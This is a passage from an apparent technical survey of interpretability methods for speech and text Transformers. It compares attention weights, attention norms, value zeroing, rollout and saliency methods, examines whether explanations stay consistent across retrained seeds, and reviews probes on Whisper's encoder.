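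In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that a two-layer Transformer can generate sequences of correctly nested brackets (a Dyck language) of any length with completely uniform attention. The first layer can give each bracket a vector for its type and depth. If the contributions of an opening bracket and its partner cancel out in the second layer, only unmatched brackets affect the total. After "[()", for example, the round brackets cancel and the square one remains, so the feed-forward network can determine that the next closing bracket must be square. The attention map doesn't show this cancellation because it occurs in the vectors being added.

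Ordinary training also produces varied attention maps. Wen and colleagues trained small models with one head per layer from 40 random starts, on two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All of the models reached at least 97% accuracy. The average squared difference between two models' maps was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, close to the 2.85 between random maps. It dropped to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer's output in advance. They do not rule out that readable patterns can emerge, and they object to judging components in isolation, not to tracing a whole circuit.

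Similar maps can also have different causes. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that create the sink in GPT-2 and notes that other models have sinks despite lacking at least one of those components. For the comparison of English and Turkish speech, variation between random starts is the more immediate problem. With only one model of each kind for a given amount of training data, even a clear difference between their maps could come from the starting weights instead of the language.

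## Attention compared with measured influence on the output

One way to check whether attention reflects influence on the output is to compare attention weights with feature-attribution scores for the same input. Researchers working on text made this comparison first and disagreed about what it showed.

### The dispute in text research

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the words with high weights should be those whose removal changes it, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of deleting it was only about 0.3. In one negative review, they moved the weight from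 "waste" to other words, such as "was", and the prediction stayed the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that a trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to produce them, then passed the weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this classifier scored 0.905 out of 1 with ordinary attention weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, although on one medical task the alternative weights did just as well as the ordinary ones. They concluded that attention can offer an explanation without being the only possible one.

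*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides of the debate relied mainly on experiments, and cites later work arguing that the answer depends on the task. The question is harder to settle for Transformers because they have many attention layers, each followed by a feed-forward network. Much of the later research therefore tries to identify what the raw attention weights leave out and add it back.

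### Attention norms

A head adds up value vectors, so a position's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as on its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the two together. If xⱼ is the vector at position j, W_V and b_V turn it into a value vector, and W_O is the head's output matrix, then

f(xⱼ) = (xⱼW_V + b_V)W_O

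is what position j has to offer, and the attention norm

‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

is how much of it reaches position i. The double bars stand for the length of a vector.

In BERT, attention weight and vector length often offset each other. The separator token between passages receives very high weights, but its vectors are short, and the rank correlation between weight and length is −0.69. Its contribution is therefore small, which supports the idea that heads attend to it when there is nothing useful to collect. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words through shorter vectors rather than lower weights. A word's rarity has a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length and 0.06 with its attention weight. The same measurement could show whether the vertical stripes in wav2vec 2.0's attention maps pass on much information or are attention sinks with little content.

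Attention norms don't account for direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other out both appear important, as could happen in the bracket models of Wen and colleagues. They also exclude whatever the feed-forward network does after the attention step.

### Value zeroing

Value zeroing measures the effect on the output of the whole layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), which introduced the method, describes it as follows. The researcher sets the value vector of position j to zero in every head, leaves all queries and keys alone, and runs the rest of the layer as usual. Because the queries and keys are unchanged, the attention weights are too, and position j simply has nothing to give. If x̃ᵢ is the normal output at position i and x̃ᵢ^(¬j) is the output without j's contribution, the score is the cosine distance between them:

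Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(x̃ᵢ, x̃ᵢ^(¬j)), where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 0 if removing position j does not change the direction of the output. The formula in the preprint of the French speech study by Mohebbi and colleagues gives the cosine itself, without subtracting it from 1. Taken literally, it would give the highest score to a position with no influence.

An invented layer with two-number vectors and no feed-forward network shows how the three measures can differ. The residual stream at position i is (1, 0). The vector from word A is (0.1, 0), and the vector from word B is (0, 2).

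| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Length of the transformed vector | 0.1 | 2 |
| Attention norm | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Value-zeroing score | 0.0003 | 0.062 |

The layer's output is (1, 0) + (0.08, 0) + (0, 0.4) = (1.08, 0.4). Word A has four times the weight of word B, but its contribution is only a fifth as long. Word A's value-zeroing score is close to zero because its vector points in almost the same direction as the output, so removing it mostly just shortens the output. Cosine distance can therefore miss a contribution that changes the output's length but barely changes its direction.

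The original tests used BERT and sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with the verb hidden. Only "pictures" shows whether the verb should be "do" or "does", so a good measure should give that word a high score. Raw attention did worse than random scores, and value zeroing did best. A second test measured how much the probability of the right verb dropped when each word was replaced with an unknown token. The rank correlation with this drop was 0.26 for value zeroing and −0.10 for raw attention. Value zeroing was the best of the methods compared, but 0.26 is still a weak correlation.

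### Attention rollout

Attention weights, norms and value zeroing all describe one layer at a time. By the upper layers, each position already holds a mixture of information from many others, so attention to position 5 is no longer attention to the fifth word. Attention rollout, the product of all layers' averaged maps, traces the mixture back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it in a version that gives each layer's attention map Aₗ and the identity matrix I equal weight:

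Âₗ = 0.5Aₗ + 0.5I,  R = Â_L ⋯ Â₂Â₁

Suppose that in layer 1, position 2 attends only to position 1, and position 3 attends only to itself. In layer 2, position 3 attends only to position 2. For position 3, the layer 2 map gives all the weight to position 2, while rollout gives 0.5 to position 3 itself and 0.25 each to positions 1 and 2.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a six-layer text encoder trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural. Rollout from the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. On a sentiment model, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlation was only slightly higher for rollout (0.13) than for raw attention (0.09).

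Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual stream. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured the split in text encoders and found that the share from other positions was well below half. Rollout also leaves out value vectors and feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats its results as describing how attention weights combine, not how the internal vectors change.

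Abnar and Zuidema also warn that, in decoders, rollout favours early tokens regardless of how much the model uses them, because every later position can attend to them. In a model such as Qwen2-Audio, which places the audio before the written prompt, this bias would make the audio look more important than it is.

### French homophones

Mohebbi and colleagues carried out the first careful test of these measures on speech. They used French recordings in which one known word determines how another is spelled. In *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books"), *livres* sounds the same as the singular *livre*. Only *les*, which sounds different from *le*, shows that the noun is plural, so *les* is the cue and *livres* is the target.

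The researchers took 1,000 such utterances from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings. In 720 of them a determiner is the cue for a noun, in 257 a pronoun is the cue for a verb, and in 23 a noun phrase is the cue for a verb. They kept only utterances in which all five models transcribed both words correctly. Three of the models were versions of Whisper. The other two, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1, are encoder-only models from the wav2vec 2.0 family. XLSR-53 was pretrained on 53 languages and XLSR-1 on French alone, and both were then fine-tuned to transcribe French.

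The researchers used forced alignment to find each word's frames, then computed three scores for every pair of words: average attention weight, average attention norm, and value zeroing. For value zeroing, they zeroed the value vectors of all of a word's frames at once within the layer and averaged the effect over only the target word's frames. This avoids much of the averaging over hundreds of frame pairs that can hide a strong link. They scaled the scores in each sentence to add up to 1 and took the cue word's share as its contribution to the target.

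In XLSR-53, the cue contributed most in the middle of the network, at layers 10, 12 and 15 of 24. A copy of the model with random weights had low, even scores in every layer. In the encoder of Whisper-medium, the cue contributed barely more than in a random copy, apart from a slight rise in some of the last layers. But the decoder relied heavily on the cue, mainly through self-attention to the word it had already generated. Value zeroing and attention norms gave largely the same pattern, but raw attention was nearly uniform and did not show it.

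Probing also supported the pattern in the encoders. The researchers trained probes to tell from the target's internal vector whether the word was singular or plural. In the XLSR encoders, accuracy jumped at around layer 10, where the cue's contribution was also high. In Whisper-medium's encoder, it jumped at layer 20, which also matches the cue's contribution. The probes provide little evidence about Whisper's decoder, because they were very accurate even on a decoder with random weights. They could probably recognise the word's written form directly.

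The other test changed the input. Replacing the cue with silence in the recording made the XLSR models much less confident in the right spelling, but had little effect on Whisper. Whisper's confidence fell sharply when the researchers instead replaced the cue with an unknown token in the text its decoder had already produced. This test provides the strongest evidence in the study because it does not depend on attention or any internal score.

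The adapted methods therefore worked on speech, at least for a dependency between two known words. The difference between the architectures makes sense because an encoder-only model has no written text to look back at. Whisper's encoder may still carry some context, as interventions by Glazer and colleagues suggest, but in this test the decoder could get the same information more easily from the text already written. Each French homophone also had only one cue. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later applied value zeroing to texts with several cues, which are still harder to set up in speech.

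### A saliency map for speech

Mohebbi and colleagues knew in advance which word should matter. This isn't known for ordinary recordings, so testing attention on them requires a separate measurement of what influenced each output word. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) developed one in *SPES* for models that write a transcript or translation token by token. It works on the spectrogram, a chart of a recording's energy at each time and frequency.

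SPES first groups neighbouring points with similar energy into patches, using a method from image processing. The patches follow the natural shapes in the sound, such as the bands of resonance in a vowel, and come in three sizes. SPES then masks a random selection of patches, runs the model and measures how far the probabilities for the next token have moved from their original values. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. After many repetitions, each point in the spectrogram receives the average divergence from the runs in which it was masked:

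S = Σₙ rₙ(1 − Mₙ) / Σₙ (1 − Mₙ)

Here rₙ is the divergence in run n, and Mₙ is 0 if the point was masked and 1 otherwise. If a point was masked in two runs, with divergences of 0.9 and 0.7, its score is their average, 0.8. SPES also scores the tokens the model has already generated, by setting their vectors to zero.

Masking replaces a patch with the recording's average energy. Many speech models, including those Fucci and colleagues used, are trained with this kind of masking, so the masked recordings differ less from their training data than recordings with inserted silence would.

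To test a saliency map, the researchers remove the parts of the input it ranks highest, a few per cent at a time, and calculate a deletion score from how the transcript deteriorates. For speech recognition, a score near 100 means that errors rose almost immediately, so the highest-ranked parts were the ones the transcript depended on.

### Cross-attention in speech recognition and translation

Many speech tools use a decoder's cross-attention to estimate when each word was spoken, or to decide when a live translation system has received enough audio to translate. This assumes that cross-attention shows which audio the model relied on. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption against SPES.

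The experiments used three encoder-decoder models trained for the study, with 125 million to 878 million parameters. The base model transcribes English only. The small and large models transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. The test recordings were about three hours of English and six hours of Italian from European Parliament debates. SPES ran the model on 20,000 masked versions of each recording.

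A saliency map has a value for every combination of time and frequency, while cross-attention has only one weight per time step. The researchers therefore kept only the highest saliency value in each time step and computed the Pearson correlation between these values and the attention weights. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

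Single heads in the base model did poorly, with correlations from −0.02 to 0.52 and none above 0.10 in the first layer. Averaging the eight heads of the last layer gave a correlation of 0.588, compared with 0.517 for the best of those heads alone. Averaging across all heads and layers gave 0.577. A tool that takes its timings from one selected head may therefore discard useful information.

To test whether the encoder caused the mismatch, Papi and colleagues made a second saliency map by setting the encoder's output vectors to zero at random time steps. Cross-attention operates directly on these vectors, in which the encoder has already mixed information between frames. The table gives the correlations for attention averaged over all heads and layers.

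| Model and task | With saliency of the audio | With saliency of the encoder output |
|---|---|---|
| Base, English transcription | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| Small, English transcription | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| Small, English to Italian | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| Small, Italian transcription | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| Small, Italian to English | 0.485 | 0.519 |

The correlations with the audio ranged from 0.49 to 0.63 across both multilingual models, and the large model's were within about 0.01 of the small model's. The correlations with the encoder output were higher for every model, at 0.52 to 0.75. Papi and colleagues attribute the increase to context mixing in the encoder. Some of it may instead arise because the encoder-output map has no frequency dimension, so it loses nothing when reduced to one value per time step.

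Attention and influence therefore differ even at the encoder's output. Raw attention weights ignore the length of the value vectors, which could explain part of the difference. In a text translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues found that attention norms, which include this length, matched German and English words more accurately than raw weights did. Papi and colleagues used raw weights, so this correction remains to be tried on speech.

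Agreement was lower for Italian speech than for English. Papi and colleagues point to the training data, which was 84% English and 16% Italian. The small model's word error rate was also about twice as high in Italian (22.3%) as in English (11.7%). With only two languages, the study cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the amount of data. It does show that the results of checking cross-attention in English may not hold for the same model's other languages.

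Deletion scores give a more direct test because they do not use SPES as the standard. On the base model, cross-attention scored 41.2, the saliency map reduced to time steps scored 52.9, and the full saliency map scored 91.3. Most of the gap between cross-attention and the full saliency map appears when the saliency map loses its frequency detail, which no attention map over time steps can recover. Comparing cross-attention with the reduced saliency map is fairer because both can only identify moments in the recording. Cross-attention still scores worse, but by a much smaller margin.

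Attention's advantage is that it takes much less time to compute. For speech, this is one answer to a question that *Order in the Court* (2021) repeats from other researchers in the dispute over text models: why does anyone use attention as an explanation when saliency methods exist? On a single graphics processor, the base model produced its transcripts and attention weights in about 2.5 minutes, while SPES took about 27 hours. For the large model, transcripts and attention weights took 3 to 6.5 minutes, while SPES took 6 to 8 days.

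### What a correlation of 0.588 means

Papi and colleagues read their correlations as shares, and conclude that cross-attention captures about half of the input's relevance and 52% to 75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. But the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for is the square of the correlation, not the correlation itself. A correlation of 0.588 therefore accounts for about 35% of the variation (0.588² ≈ 0.35).

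If a saliency map were the sum of the attention map and an unrelated map that varied just as much, attention would account for half of the variation, but the correlation would be 0.71. Squaring the multilingual models' correlations shows that attention accounts for 24% to 40% of the variation for the audio and 27% to 57% for the encoder output. If "half explanation" refers to variation explained, it therefore overstates the result for the audio.

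The squared figure describes how well one map predicts another, so it is not a share of relevance either. It depends on both the saliency map and how that map is reduced to one value per time step. In a trial on separate recordings, the last layer's correlation was 0.582 when the researchers kept the highest saliency value in each time step, but 0.466 when they took the average. They chose the highest value because it also gave better deletion scores. Random masking also adds noise to the saliency map, which would lower the correlation even if attention were a perfect guide. Running SPES twice with different masks and correlating the two maps would show how high a correlation is possible.

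None of this changes the ranking of heads, layers and tasks, or the finding that attention and measured influence overlap only in part.

### Combining attention with ablation

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, tried to improve the attention map itself. Their method, LEAF-X, produces a score for each audio frame and each written token in four steps. It begins by giving every head a weight based on its entropy H over T frames:

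w = (1 − H / ln T)^(1/τ)

LEAF-X gives a weight of 1 to a head that attends to a single frame and 0 to a head that spreads its attention evenly. The setting τ controls how quickly the weight falls from 1 to 0. LEAF-X also multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the token's probability, so that attention with no effect on the output counts for less. It combines the layers using a form of rollout. Finally, it switches off the cross-attention of one layer at a time and gives more weight to the layers where this makes the token less likely.

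The researchers compared LEAF-X with seven other methods on Whisper-large-v3, using English audiobooks. They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Deletion error (lower is better) | Overlap with the spoken word (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cross-attention | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| SaCo, an earlier attention-based method | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| LEAF-X without entropy weighting | 0.57 | 0.62 |
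| LEAF-X without ablation | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.72 |

LEAF-X clearly outperformed raw attention, and results were similar with a second model, Canary-Qwen-2.5B, on recorded talks. LEAF-X's lead over SaCo is less certain because the estimated spread of the deletion scores is 0.03 to 0.07. The ablation step contributed only 0.03. Most of the gain depended on entropy weighting, which is risky because a head that sends all its attention to a sink also has low entropy and would receive the highest weight. The gradient step may correct for this, but the overall scores are not enough to tell.

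Overlap with the spoken word also measures whether an explanation marks the frames where a forced aligner places the word, not whether the explanation is valid. In the French homophones, the information that decided the spelling was in a different word, so a correct explanation for an encoder-only model would have to mark frames outside the target word, which would lower its overlap score.

LEAF-X is therefore a better way of using attention, but it does not settle how far attention reflects influence. Ranjan and colleagues did not include SPES among the seven methods, and their rescaled deletion scores are not comparable with those of Papi and colleagues. LEAF-X still gives only one value per moment in the recording, so it cannot show which frequencies mattered. It needs far less computation than SPES, because even the full version takes at most one extra run per layer for each token, plus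 the gradient calculation. Ranjan and colleagues recommend it as an aid for checking transcripts, not as proof of what caused them.

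## Whether explanations repeat when a speech model is retrained

A speech model retrained from a different random start may perform just as well but produce a different saliency map. Testing whether one copy's explanations are valid cannot reveal this, so researchers must test reliability separately by comparing copies, although a reliable explanation can still be wrong.

In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) studies a fake-speech detector that combines a speech encoder, WavLM, with handcrafted measurements of the voice and the recording channel. An attention map shows which of 13 WavLM layers these measurements draw on. When Won resampled the test recordings 200 times, the maps had an average rank correlation of 0.99. Won trained the detector only once, so this figure measures stability across recordings, not across retrained models. Won also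 removed one layer at a time from the attention step. For replayed recordings, removing a layer tended to do more harm if it had received more attention (rank correlation 0.62). For synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 13 layers.

### Nine copies of each classifier

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec2-base, a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 encoder, nine times for each of three tasks, each time with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Two of the tasks were to identify the speaker and to identify the speaker's gender, using 301 recordings from each of 40 people in Common Voice. The third was to identify the action, object and location that make up the intent of a spoken command. They froze the convolutional network at the bottom of the model, so it produced the same frames in every copy.

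They measured agreement between the copies' predictions with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

| Task | Accuracy | Agreement on all recordings | Agreement where at least one copy erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.356 |
| Speaker | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.677 |
| Intent: action | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.520 |
| Intent: object | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.602 |
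| Intent: location | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.591 |

They then applied four attribution methods to every copy. Saliency, in the narrow sense, is the gradient of the output with respect to each input value. Integrated gradients compares the recording x with a baseline x′, here silence, and adds up the gradients on the straight path between them:

IGₖ = (xₖ − x′ₖ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xₖ dt

F is the model's score for a class, and k is one input value. Feature ablation silences one stretch of the recording at a time and records how much the output changes. LIME silences many random combinations of stretches and fits a linear model to the results,

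g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d,

where zₖ is 1 if stretch k is audible and 0 if it is silent. The weight wₖ is that stretch's score. On the waveform, feature ablation and LIME used stretches of 10 milliseconds, the finest resolution that the researchers could afford to compute.

Each method scored three kinds of input: the raw waveform, a spectrogram, and the output of the frozen convolutional network. The researchers compared the scores without aggregation, summed over 20-millisecond frames, and averaged over words, using a forced aligner to find the word boundaries. In a separate condition, feature ablation and LIME silenced whole words directly, as Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues had done in 2024.

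### Inter-seed agreement

To compare two copies i and j, Shen and colleagues take the top-scoring 20% of positions from each explanation and count the overlap. Inter-seed agreement (ISA) is the average overlap across N recordings:

ISA = (1/N) Σₙ |top(Aᵢ)ₙ ∩ top(Aⱼ)ₙ| / |top(Aᵢ)ₙ|

Here Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the two copies' attribution scores. In a recording with 50 segments, each copy's top 20% contains ten segments. If the two lists share six, the agreement is 0.6. If both rankings are random, each segment on one list has a 20% chance of being on the other, so the lists share two on average and the average agreement is 0.2. The researchers report the distribution of agreement over all 36 pairs of the nine copies.

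The fixed 20% makes intermediate values hard to interpret. Suppose one word decides the answer and fills 10% of the recording, and both copies rank every part of it at the top. The other half of each list is then filled with irrelevant segments. If their order is random, the expected agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/9, or about 0.56, even though the copies agree about the word. Comparing methods on the same recordings is therefore more informative than measuring how far a score falls below 1.

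Without aggregation, agreement was below 0.6 for nearly every combination of method, input and task. The exception was integrated gradients on the convolutional network's output for the gender task, where agreement had a median of about 0.7 and a wide spread. Integrated gradients was generally the most reliable method, while agreement for LIME was mostly just above chance. The choice of method mattered more than the type of input.

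Summing over frames or averaging over words did not change this pattern. Agreement stayed below 0.6 even for intent, which one would expect to depend on particular words. When the researchers silenced whole words instead, agreement on intent rose sharply, though less for location than for action and object. They suggest that commands may contain redundant clues to the location. For gender and speaker, no combination of method and input was consistently reliable.

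### Why the order of operations matters

Averaging the scores within a word and silencing the whole word both give one score per word, but they measure different things. Suppose the word "lights" lasts 400 milliseconds, or 40 stretches of 10 milliseconds, and the classifier recognises it as long as half of it is audible. Silencing any single stretch leaves the probability of the right answer at about 0.95, so all 40 scores and their average are close to zero. Silencing the whole word might lower the probability to 0.30, a score of 0.65. The average misses this effect because each of the 40 measurements left the rest of the word audible.

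The small scores that remain may come almost entirely from chance differences between the copies, which would then determine the ranking. Shen and colleagues consider this the likely cause of the low agreement. Gradients have a similar weakness because they measure the effect of a tiny change in one value while its neighbours still carry the same information. The researchers also kept the signs of the scores, so positive and negative values within a word could cancel out.

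LIME also has to estimate many weights at once, one for each 10-millisecond stretch, so a three-second recording needs 300. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021) used 8,192 masked versions of each input to get stable explanations of music and audio classifiers with only 20 segments. *Two-level Explanations in Music Emotion Recognition* (2019) used 50,000 instead of LIME's default of 1,000. Shen and colleagues do not report how many they used, so too few masked versions may explain part of LIME's poor result.

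*Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, still computes scores first, using the gradient-based method Grad-CAM, and averages them over each phoneme afterwards. Shen and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, so their result does not show that these scores are unreliable, but averaging alone is not a reason to trust them.

### Unreliable methods or different cues

Low agreement between explanations may mean that the methods are unreliable, or that the nine copies use different parts of the recording. Shen and colleagues assume that copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model use comparable features, especially when all of them are highly accurate. They support this by showing that the copies' predictions agree almost perfectly on the test recordings.

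That agreement is weak evidence, because copies that are right 99.9% of the time can rarely disagree. The gender test set had about 2,400 recordings, so each copy made only two or three errors, too few for the agreement of 0.356 on recordings with errors to show much either way. Shen and colleagues cite *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) for the same assumption, but that paper warns that similar predictions do not guarantee similar reasoning. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) goes further and proves that, for any binary classifier, one can construct another that gives the same labels but has arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. The proof does not show that ordinary retraining produces such a pair.

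For intent, the study's results largely resolve the objection. The same nine copies agreed much more when the researchers silenced whole words than when they averaged fine-grained scores over words. Silencing should have exposed any difference in which words the copies relied on, so the low agreement after averaging must come mostly from the method. Silencing might seem reliable only because it always favours the longest word, but that bias should also have raised agreement for gender and speaker.

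The objection holds for gender and speaker. A voice is audible throughout a recording, and Shen and colleagues suggest that these models may use redundant clues spread over the whole utterance. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) reports strong redundancy in clinical speech data. Classifiers trained on only the first second of each recording did about as well on full recordings as those trained on all of it, and removing the first second did not hurt performance either. The study attributes this to recording conditions that are present throughout. When any part of a recording is enough, two copies of a model can rely on different parts, so their explanations can differ without either being wrong.

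An experiment to separate the two possibilities would first have to measure the noise in the explanation method. Integrated gradients and feature ablation always give the same scores for a given model and input, but LIME does not. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of an unchanged model and got different sets of top features. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this noise as the average rank correlation between repeated LIME runs on the same image and model. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) found that, in models of online courses, feature importance varied widely across five model seeds and much less across five seeds for the explanation method. That study used counterfactual explanations, so the proportions may differ for LIME on speech.

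The next step would be to silence the segments that rank highest in copy A's map but low in copy B's, then run both copies on the edited audio. The researcher would also need to silence random segments of the same length and compare the effects.

| Effect on copy A | Effect on copy B | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The copies use different segments, and A's map is right about A |
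| Large | Large | The copies share a cue that B's map missed |
| Small | Small | A's map is wrong, or other segments carry the same information |

Atanasova and colleagues offer a test that does not require silencing anything. It compares pairs of models trained from different seeds, measuring how much their internal activations and their explanations differ on the same text. A good method's explanations should differ more when the activations differ more. No method did best in every case. Activations are an imperfect guide to which cues a model uses, since two models can encode the same cue in different ways.

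Another option is to plant a cue that every copy has to use. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) did this with text in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. They fine-tuned 200 copies of a model on ten-word sentences in which only a first name, "John" or "James", determined the class, and kept 100 copies with perfect accuracy. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network to score each word. Each copy's explanation correlated almost perfectly with the average of the others. When they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation for that class fell to around 0.7.

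This supports Shen and colleagues' explanation for speech, that explanations repeat best when one word decides the answer. However, correlation and inter-seed agreement can differ greatly because a single very high score dominates a correlation. Copies of the model could rank the other nine words at random and still correlate almost perfectly, but their inter-seed agreement would be only about 0.56, since the top 20% of ten words is "John" plus one random word. A speech version of the experiment could use a short tone to determine the class and vary whether the tone occurs once or throughout the recording.

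### Earlier tests of LIME on speech

LIME had looked much better in an earlier test of validity. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) applied it to a phoneme recogniser, using recordings from TIMIT in which linguists had marked every phoneme by hand. They used one sentence read by all 630 speakers and checked how often the correct segment was among those LIME ranked highest.

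| Method | Ranked first | In the top three | In the top three, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on the marked segments | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| LIME with masking limited to a sliding window | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| The same with equal segments of 70 ms | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.12 |

Both the resolution and the task favoured LIME, because the segments were about seven times as long as those of Shen and colleagues and a phoneme depends mainly on the sound around it. The figure of 0.96 is also somewhat generous, because nearly 40% of the marked phonemes overlapped more than one 70-millisecond segment, and finding any one of those segments counted as a success. Like the overlap score for LEAF-X, the test relies on the assumption that the evidence for a sound occurs at the same time as the sound.

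*Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023), by the same researchers, had also compared explanations across three speech recognisers. One method's explanations shared 98% of their frames, but they covered 92% of the recording on average, so random selections of the same size would share about 92%. Another method's explanations covered 56% and shared 74%, a clearer improvement on chance. Some disagreement was to be expected because the recognisers had different designs.

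### Music and multilingual models

No one seems to have run comparable tests on retrained music generators or multilingual text models. Studies of music models have kept the model fixed and either checked how many masked versions LIME needs for a stable result or changed what fills the masked parts. *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (Mishra, Benetos and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations of a singing detector depended on this filler, and that the average magnitude of the spectrogram worked best for explanations over time. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* found little difference between zeros, the minimum and the average, so the effect may depend on the model. Shen and colleagues used only silence, and repeating their test with another filler would show whether that choice lowered agreement.

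Text researchers have tested whether explanations change with the random seed since at least 2019, when *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* found that gradient-based explanations differed between training runs. Sparse autoencoder features also vary between runs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in a second training run fell from 91.8% to 54.5% as the dictionary grew from 512 to 32,768 features. Loncour and colleagues tested English and French, but they used a separate model and different tasks for each language, so they could not isolate the effect of language.

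The closest multilingual work, *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022), concerns the validity of explanations. Zaman and Belinkov aligned the words of translated sentences to test explanations across languages. They found that the methods that scored best on faithfulness were not those that best matched human judgements. Testing several fine-tuned copies of one multilingual model on these aligned sentences would show whether explanations vary more between training runs in some languages than in others.

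## Reading intermediate layers with probes and vocabulary projections

Attribution methods score parts of the input. Probes and the logit lens examine the vectors inside the network instead, and both rest on the same calculation, which multiplies an internal vector h by a matrix W to get one score per label:

scores = Wh + b

A linear probe learns W and b from labelled examples. The logit lens uses the model's own output matrix instead, so it needs no training and its labels are the vocabulary tokens. A probe can detect a property stored in any direction of the vector, even one that no later layer uses, while the logit lens misses everything outside the directions that the output matrix uses.

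### Probes on Whisper's encoder

Whisper's encoder has no vocabulary to project onto, so probes are the natural first method. Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on individual layers of Whisper-large-v3's 32-layer encoder, after averaging each layer's vectors over the whole recording.

| Property | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 25 | 94.6% |
| Clean or noisy recording | 27 | 90.0% |
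| Accent (four groups) | 22 | 97.0% |

Before the first layer, probe accuracy was only 55.5% for gender and 58.4% for noise, so both properties become much easier to recover as the recording passes through the network. Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same encoder, answered correctly 87.8% of the time when asked for the speaker's gender. The researchers conclude that the model encodes more information than its answers show. But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled recordings, which may explain some of its seven-point lead over the model's answers.

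The noise labels come from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings divided into "clean" and "other" by how many errors an earlier speech recogniser made on each speaker. The "other" half therefore contains unfamiliar accents and voices as well as noise, and the probe may respond to any of these.

The accent result of 97.0% at layer 22 is harder to accept. An appendix to the preprint by Glazer and colleagues gives 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25, but has no row for layer 22. The appendix figures for each accent are all even percentages, which would fit 50 test recordings per accent, whereas the main text reports 337 in total. The two results probably come from different tests, and the lower figures are safer to rely on.

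The researchers also synthesised single words from categories such as fruits, clothing and countries, and trained probes to tell two categories apart. Average accuracy reached 85.6% in the last encoder layer, which they take as evidence that the encoder represents meaning. Sound could explain part of this accuracy, because many country names share endings, as "Austria" and "Nigeria" do, and countries were the easiest category to separate. A probe trained on the phonemes alone would show how much of the accuracy depends on meaning.

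None of these results shows that Whisper uses gender, accent or word category when it transcribes. Voice pitch affects almost every acoustic measurement, so an encoder could represent gender even if no later layer used it. To test whether Whisper uses one of these properties, a researcher would have to remove the probe's direction from the vectors and see whether the transcript changes.

### Predicting transcription errors

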